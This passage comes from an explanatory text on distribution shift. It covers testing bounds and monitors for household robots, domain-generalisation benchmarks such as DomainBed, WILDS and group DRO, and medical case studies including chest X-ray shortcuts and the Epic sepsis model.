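Suppose that none of the 420 trials in a study like Figure's were harmful. (This is an assumption for the example, not a reported result.) The bound is then 0.71%. For a robot that does three tasks a day, that still allows about eight harmful acts a year:

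| Trials, none of them harmful | Upper bound on $h$ | Harmful acts per robot at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 79 a year |
| 420 | 0.71% | 8 a year |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 a year |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in nine years |

Thirty thousand five-minute trials would take 2,500 hours of robot time. Even if no harmful acts occurred in those trials, a fleet of 100,000 robots could still cause about 11,000 incidents a year. If one harmful act occurred during testing, the developer would need about 47,000 trials to establish the same 0.01% bound.

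The calculation is also valid only if the trials are a fair sample of the homes where people will use the robot. If only one of the 30 homes had a marble worktop, about 14 of the 420 trials would take place there. Fourteen trials without damage are compatible with a 19% chance of damage each time the robot works near marble.

A developer can reduce the number of trials needed by staging the dangerous situation. Suppose one task in 100 involves a surface that the cleaner would damage. If 300 staged trials cause no damage, the upper bound on the rate of such damage is about 1% for those tasks, and so about 0.01% for all tasks. Without staging, it would take 30,000 trials to establish the same bound. This method works only for dangers that the developer has thought of and whose frequency is known, so it would miss the risk to a pet that nobody considered.

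### Detecting failures and falling back

Since testing cannot rule out every rare harm, a robot also needs to detect when it is about to fail and do something safer. It can use its own confidence as a signal, but confidence often stays too high on unfamiliar inputs. A separate model can instead check each proposed action. Researchers at Anthropic tested general-purpose AI models as supervisors of vision-language-action policies. Newer supervisors were better at detecting actions that would fail and less likely to approve whatever the policy proposed.

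However, the policy did worse with a supervisor than alone on tasks it could already do, although the best supervisors had closed most of that gap. On tasks the policy could not do alone, the strongest supervisors improved the results. This suggests that developers should use a supervisor selectively.

False alarms are the main reason to have a monitor check only actions that are hard to undo, such as spraying or cutting. Suppose a robot does five-minute tasks, one in 1,000 of which includes a harmful action, and a monitor checks the robot once a second. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it interrupts each task three times on average and raises about 3,000 false alarms for every harmful action, so the owner would soon switch the monitor off. If it checks only actions that are hard to undo, and each task has two of these, it raises about 20 false alarms for every harmful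 action.

How cautious the monitor should be depends on what an interruption costs. If $q$ is the probability that an action causes damage, $H$ the cost of the damage and $a$ the cost of asking a person, the robot should ask when

$$qH > a$$

If damage would cost £500 and an interruption costs 50p, the robot should ask whenever the probability of damage, $q$, exceeds 0.1%. To apply this rule exactly, a monitor would have to be calibrated at very small probabilities, which takes as many trials as measuring rare harms. A fixed rule for a few dangerous actions is easier to test.

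Some robots in commercial use already ask for help. Rivière and Denain describe Vulcan, an Amazon warehouse robot that calls a person when it can't handle an item. Loki Robotics, which runs cleaning robots in offices and on campuses, told them that people had to take over remotely in many unusual cases. Asking for help is practical when trained staff are on duty, but a household robot may be working while its owner is out. Physical Intelligence says its robots could in future ask for help in unfamiliar situations. In the π0.5 experiments, the model's commands went to the motors without any separate collision detection.

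When nobody is available, the robot needs a fallback action, and stopping is not always safe. Rivière and Denain note that delivery robots occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road. Freezing while holding a pan over a flame is also dangerous. Developers therefore have to choose a fallback for each kind of task and test it in unfamiliar rooms too. A robot carrying a glass can put it down on the nearest clear surface, if it can still find one, and a robot that does not recognise a worktop can leave the stain for its owner to clean.

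## Benchmark comparisons: which training methods help across many shifts

The robots in these field trials differed in data, size and hardware, which makes it hard to tell which training method copes best with a new setting. For a fairer comparison, researchers give every method the same recorded data. The usual design has four steps:

1. Collect labelled examples of one task from several settings, such as photographs of animals from several places.
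2. Hold one setting out.
3. Train each method on the other settings and measure its accuracy on the one held out.
4. Repeat with a different setting held out each time, and average the results.

The baseline is ordinary training on the pooled data, which minimises the average loss and ignores which setting each example came from. The other methods use that information. CORAL, for example, penalises a network if its internal features have different averages or correlations in different settings. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every setting. Mixup trains on blends of examples from two settings.

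### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight special methods on seven image datasets. Their testbed, DomainBed, gave each method the same network, the same data and 20 random choices of hyperparameters, which are values such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. They ran the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks. These are some of the accuracies on held-out settings:

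| Method | Wildlife cameras | Photos, sketches, paintings and other styles (DomainNet) | Coloured digits | Average of all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.2% | 41.2% | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| CORAL | 46.4% | 41.8% | 51.7% | 67.2% |
| Mixup | 48.9% | 39.6% | 51.9% | 67.1% |
| IRM | 47.9% | 35.7% | 51.8% | 66.0% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 47.0% | 33.7% | 52.0% | 65.5% |

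No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On photographs and drawings of household and office objects, for example, it reached 67.5%, against 65.5% for the best earlier method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning. Much of the progress reported in earlier papers had therefore come from comparing new methods with weak baselines. The special methods might still help with other data.

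### Choosing a model without test labels

Each method in DomainBed produced 20 candidate models for each held-out setting, and somebody had to pick one. Without labels from the new setting, the choice itself depends on an assumption about the shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- Pick the model that is most accurate on spare data from the training settings. This assumes that the new setting is similar to them.
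- Hold out each training setting in turn, and pick the hyperparameters that work best on average. This assumes that the new setting differs from the training settings about as much as they differ from one another.
- Pick the model that is most accurate on labelled data from the new setting. No developer could do this before deployment, but some earlier papers may have done it without saying so.

Results on the coloured digits, the standard test for IRM, depend heavily on the rule for choosing which trained model to keep. When the setting with misleading colours is held out, models that rely on colour score higher on spare data from the other two settings. With spare data used to choose the model, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With labelled data from the new setting used instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%.

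Choosing models with test labels can make even a useless method look good. Suppose 20 models have accuracies in the new setting that vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will be about 3.7 points above average, so a researcher who uses test labels to pick it will appear to have a method that much better than that of a researcher who picks without them. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose the hyperparameters.

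### WILDS

Many of the DomainBed datasets test artificial shifts, such as from photographs to cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours at a hospital absent from the training data. iWildCam contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, and the task is to identify animals at new cameras. The iWildCam score, macro F1, gives rare and common species equal weight.

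| Dataset and score | Familiar conditions, ordinary training | Shifted, ordinary training | Shifted, CORAL | Shifted, IRM | Shifted, group method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Online comments, accuracy for the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

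Models trained the ordinary way lost 23 points at the new hospital and 16 at the new cameras, and the special methods rarely recovered any of the loss. The exception was the dataset of online comments, where the task is to detect abuse and the score is accuracy on the demographic group the model classifies least accurately. The 92.2 in that row is the average over all comments. The gains from CORAL and IRM on this dataset came from an implementation detail that showed the models more examples from small groups.

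Accuracy may drop partly because the new inputs are harder, as with noisy speech. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues checked for this by training a second model on a mixture of old and new settings and testing both models on the same new images. The 48.6 for satellite images is the accuracy of the model trained on the mixture, so the drop to 32.3 is not due to harder images.

The gaps are also unusually large, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops in performance. They left out several real shifts that caused little loss. They also left out records of police stops in New York, on which a model was much less accurate for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training separate models for the worst-served groups did not reduce the differences, so distribution shift was not the cause.

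Results from WILDS and DomainBed differ on which validation data works best for choosing a model. In DomainBed, using spare data from the training settings worked better than holding out one training setting at a time. In WILDS, validation data from additional settings, such as cameras used for neither training nor testing, worked as well as spare data from the training settings or better. Koh and colleagues suggest that this is because the WILDS datasets have many similar settings, whereas in DomainBed a model that does well on cartoons may not do well on photographs.

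### Group distributionally robust optimisation

The method that helped most with the online comments is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It divides the training data into groups and minimises the risk of the worst one:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; R_g(f)$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the risk of model $f$ on group $g$. A low value protects against any change in the proportions of the groups, because the average loss over a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst group.

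Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a practical way to train large networks for this goal. Each group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to 1. In simplified form, each training step raises the weights of groups with a high loss $\ell_g$ and then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the weighted loss:

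$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}\,e^{\eta \ell_{h}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \sum_g q_g \nabla \ell_g(\theta)$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\alpha$ control the step sizes. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With $\eta$ = 0.1, the second group's weight rises to 0.52 after one step. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 0.83 after 20 steps. In practice, the extra weight reduces the second group's loss, and the weights stabilize.

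One of the test datasets, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so the background is a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues made four groups from the two kinds of bird and the two backgrounds. They did the same with hair colour and gender in photographs of celebrities, and with sentence pairs in which words like "never" usually indicate a contradiction. They also tested simple reweighting, which makes every group equally common in training:

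| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Group DRO greatly improved accuracy on the worst group and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. But it worked only when something prevented the network from fitting the training data perfectly. When networks were trained to classify hair colour without such a limit, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. A network that fits every example has almost no loss in any group, so changing the groups' weights has little effect, as with importance weights in large networks.

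Sagawa and colleagues solved this problem by stopping training early or by strongly penalising large parameters. Neither method helps without group DRO, because ordinary training fits rare groups poorly when the network cannot fit every example. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty reduced the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 21.3%, while group DRO with the same penalty reached 84.6%. Because networks overfit small groups more, a further refinement adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, so a group with a hundredth as many examples has ten times as much added to its loss.

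Group DRO suits shifts in which familiar groups change in frequency, and it requires someone to know which groups matter and label them in the training data. The online comments dataset meets these conditions. A shift to a new hospital doesn't meet the first, because the new hospital's data are not a mixture of data from the old ones. Similarly, the hardest wildlife camera in the training data may be hard because its lens is dirty, and giving its images more weight in training would not help at a new site.

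Group DRO can also make results worse when losses are not comparable between groups. In speech recognition, for example, longer recordings tend to have a higher loss. *CTC-DRO* (2025) reports that, in a test on several languages, plain group DRO raised the character error rate for the worst language, Cantonese, from 66.9% to 105.4%, and doubled the average error rate. The paper proposes matching the lengths of the recordings across groups and smoothing the objective.

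More recent work gets large gains by using some information about the new setting. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that needs only a small number of unlabelled examples from the new setting. It beat ordinary training by 38.9 points on a version of Waterbirds and by 49.5 on the celebrity photographs. Some older methods that make the features of old and new inputs similar did worse than ordinary training, because they can align the backgrounds instead of the birds. Both datasets have one strong, known shortcut, so the gains may be much smaller on data like those in WILDS.

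### Accuracy on the line

If special methods rarely help, a developer might simply look for the most accurate model on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this often works. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy in a new setting against its accuracy in the old one. For many shifts the points lay close to a line:

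$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on } p^*) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on } p_0) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies bunch together. The fit had an $R^2$ (1 means a perfect line) of 0.996 for a newly collected version of ImageNet and 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS. With $a$ = 0.7 and $b$ = 0, models with accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% on familiar data would drop to 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8% in the new setting, keeping the same ranking.

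A simple calculation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the inputs for labels $y = \pm 1$ follow bell curves around $y\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. A linear classifier whose weights form a vector $\theta$ of length 1 has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Now let the shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiply $\sigma$ by $\gamma$ and move the mean by $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The accuracy becomes

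$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu + \beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}\right)$$

When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a random direction $\Delta$ is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is close to zero (about $1/\sqrt{d}$). The remaining terms give a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, which is the same for every classifier. The argument fails if the shift is not random and affects the features a model relies on.

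Changing the size of a network, the length of training or the amount of data from the same source moved models along the line but not above it. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy in the new setting minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. This measure separates robustness from ordinary accuracy. Many changes that improve accuracy under shift add no effective robustness.

### When the line fails

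For some shifts, no straight line usefully predicts accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the familiar data. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The correlation was also weak when they added random noise to small photographs ($R^2$ = 0.44). $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, which agrees with their theory.

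Higher accuracy on familiar data can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut for identifying the type of building, and they added random errors to the labels of half the images. Among networks that had memorised all the labels, including the wrong ones, the relation between the two accuracies was negative. It was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the networks had not memorised the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early.

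Their explanation is that no genuine feature accounts for a wrong label, so a network can memorise it only by using irrelevant details of the image. Each detail has a small weight and does little harm on familiar data. If a shift moves $k$ such details in an unfavourable direction, their combined effect grows in proportion to $k$, while random variation grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, so the shift eventually outweighs the genuine features. More data can make this worse because there are more wrong labels to memorise. At an error rate of 1%, a dataset of 10,000 images has 100 wrong labels and one of a million has 10,000. In a linear simulation with wrong labels, larger datasets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data. An error rate of one half is extreme, but labels collected automatically from the web do contain mistakes.

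*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (Baranger and Maison, 2025) tested whether noise also breaks the line for spoken commands. Baranger and Maison trained 40 networks of different designs and sizes under each of several conditions. The line fit fairly well for networks trained on clean speech and tested with background noise at 5 dB ($R^2$ = 0.71), except among the least accurate ones. It fit better for networks trained on noisy speech ($R^2$ above 0.87). This does not contradict Sanyal and colleagues, because the noise was in the audio and the labels were correct. The relation was weaker for commands from other speech collections. It almost disappeared with features from HuBERT, a large pretrained speech model, because all the networks then did about equally well.

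The same experiments show that a method can help with one shift and hurt with another. These are the error rates of the best network for each kind of training:

| Training | Clean commands | Noise at 5 dB, similar to the training noise | Noise at 5 dB, from another source | Volunteers' recordings from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 2.7% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| Noisy speech | 2.1% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
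| Noisy speech, HuBERT features | 1.5% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 2.0% |

Training with noise halved the errors in unfamiliar noise but nearly doubled the errors on new speakers. Using pretrained features removed that increase. A benchmark with only noisy versions of the original recordings would not have revealed the increase.

### Underspecification

The scatter on Camelyon17 is an example of underspecification, as described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that are equally accurate on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. Their training may differ only in the random starting point. An ordinary test set cannot distinguish between these models, so the developer picks one more or less by chance. Stress tests, which use deliberately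 altered or unusual inputs, can reveal the differences before deployment, but only for the kinds of input the developer thinks to test.

How often this matters is less clear. Across eight of the WILDS datasets, results varied only slightly more between repeated training runs in new settings (an average standard deviation of 2.6 points) than in familiar ones (2.0 points). Koh and colleagues suggest that training on several settings, and choosing models with data from another, may already rule out many of the bad models.

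### Why web-scale models hold up better

While the special methods were making little progress, models trained on huge collections of web data became much more robust. The best-known early example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP lost about 6 points of accuracy on the new version of ImageNet, compared with about 12 for most models trained on ImageNet.

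In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text during classification, and the loss function. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one network on the captions and another on ordinary class labels. The two networks had similar effective robustness, so captions alone do not help. Earlier studies had found that random subsets of a dataset give the same effective robustness as the whole, which rules out size. Only changing the source of the images made a large difference.

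Two explanations remain. A model trained on varied images may learn more general features, which work even on images unlike any in its training data. Or the web may contain images like those in the tests, in which case the tests no longer measure performance in a new setting.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated the two. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches and paintings) or ambiguous. With classifiers trained on these labels, they extracted 57 million clear photographs and 16 million clear renditions from a web collection. They then trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million images and tested them on photographs and renditions:

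| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on them fell by more than half, but accuracy on photographs did not suffer. The ratio between the first and third rows was about the same for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so there is no sign that scale alone would close the gap. In a 2023 study, some of the same researchers removed near-copies of the test images from the web data and found that CLIP still did well. But at least 11 million renditions remained in that data, so the model still trained on many other drawings.

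CLIP's success on sketches and paintings therefore comes mostly from their resemblance to its training images, though general features still play some part. The model trained only on photographs did far better than chance on renditions, and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The photograph-only model was also as robust as the full web model to unusual photographs, such as objects from odd angles. This could be due to general features or to the many odd photographs on the web, and the experiment did not separate these two explanations for photographs. The same doubt applies to Whisper, whose training audio from the web probably included many recordings made in noisy rooms.

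*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretraining data determine how a language model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. Model size and even large differences in architecture had little effect. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides some evidence that models can learn general features. Two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, became better at resisting new types of shortcut after fine-tuning on examples of other types. But they became less accurate on ordinary images, perhaps because they had learned to avoid the obvious answer.

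The reason a pretrained model works in a new setting matters less to a developer if that setting is common on the web. A model that recognises sketches because it has seen sketches is still useful for sketches. The reason matters more for a private factory or a rare disease, whose images may not be in any public collection. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that pretrained models should therefore be tested on data they have not seen, and that the best way to fine-tune them may be different for such data. For instance, forcing a pretrained model to ignore all differences between settings could make it forget useful features.

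### Settings outside the benchmark

If a supposedly general method does worse than ordinary training in even one held-out setting, as CORAL did at the Camelyon17 test hospital, developers should not rely on it elsewhere without testing it. Success in a held-out setting is weaker evidence, and its strength depends more on the number of settings than on the number of images. Suppose a model does well in all of $k$ held-out settings, and these are a random sample of the places where people will use it. The 95% upper bound on the share of places where it fails is then $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$, which is 95% for one setting, 45% for five and 5% for 60. Camelyon17 has tens of thousands of test images from a single hospital, so it measures accuracy at that hospital precisely but gives little information about accuracy at others.

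The calculation does not apply to settings that nobody thought to include, because they had no chance of being sampled. A cleaning robot could succeed in 60 buildings without pets and still wash the first cat it encounters with soap. When developers know the new setting, they may not need a general method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that a person who wanted to classify cartoons would normally start by collecting and labelling a few.

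## Case studies: medical models in new hospitals and clinics

Medicine has the best-documented cases of models moved from one place to another, because companies often sell one model to hundreds of hospitals and hospitals record what later happens to each patient. Researchers can use those records to check the model's answers at each new site. A developer can also visit a hospital and describe its patients before the model is used there.

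### External validation and AUC

Internal validation tests a model on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, while external validation uses patients from other hospitals.

A diagnostic model gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital acts on scores above some threshold. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients above the threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients below it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

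The AUC does not depend on the threshold. It also stays the same under pure label shift, when only the frequency of the disease changes. The share of alerts that are right, called the positive predictive value (PPV), does change. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $\pi$ of patients who are sick,

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

If a model flags 60% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, 40% of its alerts are correct in a hospital where 10% of patients are sick, but only 6% are correct in one where 1% are sick.

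### Chest X-rays: recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on Mount Sinai's images, one on the NIH's and one on both, then measured each network's AUC on new images:

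| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two networks each did worse at the other hospital than at their own. The third scored very well on the pooled images but was much less accurate on either hospital's images alone. This can happen because 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. If we randomly draw one patient with pneumonia and one without from the pool, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about three times in four. A network can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital, without using the lungs. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

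The AUC therefore fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana mostly because the first figure was inflated. The network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana than the other two networks. But only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 is 0.745 to 0.885).

To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided:

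| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the familiar hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its scores rose at the familiar hospitals but not in Indiana, where they may have fallen. The network was thus using hospital identity as a shortcut, like the position of the stars and moons in the earlier example.

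Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

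The labelling standards differed too. Software labelled a Mount Sinai image as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may therefore come from a change in how labels relate to images.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. Epic Systems, whose record software more than half of US hospitals use, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It developed the model on about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* gives the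 reported AUC as 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. Doctors gave antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of these cases, so the hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

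Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration with a low threshold, and that each hospital must tune the model before using it (Jercich 2021, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases, and its AUC would have been the same. Epic also fairly defended the model's purpose by pointing out that the 183 patients might otherwise have gone unnoticed. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company said its model flagged 27% fewer patients than a common but cruder scoring rule while finding more of the septic ones.

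The gap between 0.63 and the developer's figures has several possible causes. One is that the relation between inputs and outputs changed, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and the researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

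The model may also have used a shortcut. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes later research suggesting that the model's data reflect what clinicians already believe. Such a model can appear accurate on old records without giving doctors any new information.

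Sepsis is also harder to predict in some hospitals' patients. In a study of nine hospitals summarised in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from very sick patients' other symptoms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

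### The second version, tuned at each site

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Hospitals can also fine-tune the new model on their own records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The new version beat the old one at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. The researchers then set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

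| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

If a hospital like Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, so even a tuned model needs a local threshold. A mismatch with the training data probably doesn't explain all of the remaining spread in AUC, since every site had trained the model on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues think sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival.

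The study had no untuned version for comparison, so it could not measure how much the local tuning contributed. The alerts were also live, so if one led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders could help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 criteria and make the model appear to have been right. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

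Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by using a silent trial, in which clinicians did not see the model's scores. They trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters from the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and tested it on 198,494 later encounters. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition for quality reporting and 0.85 under one for public health surveillance. The definition alone can therefore change the AUC by 0.09. This supports the view that part of the original gap at Michigan came from differing definitions of sepsis.

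As with the pooled X-rays, easy comparisons between groups of patients also raised the overall AUC. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning would be most useful, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

The evidence on whether this version relies on shortcuts is mixed. The AUC under Sepsis-3 also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues ignored scores from after the first order for a lactate test, which often means a doctor suspects sepsis. It did not fall when they ignored scores from after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. At the four health systems, counting only scores from before the first order of any of these kinds lowered the AUC by at most 0.03.

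More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the second.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, can blind these patients if nobody catches it early. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist, and the results can take ten weeks. Google built a model that grades the images in minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports that, on 25,326 images from the Thai screening programme, the model found 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for human graders. The test included only images good enough to grade.

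For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 clinics. Nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images for poor quality, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse believed the eye was healthy. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

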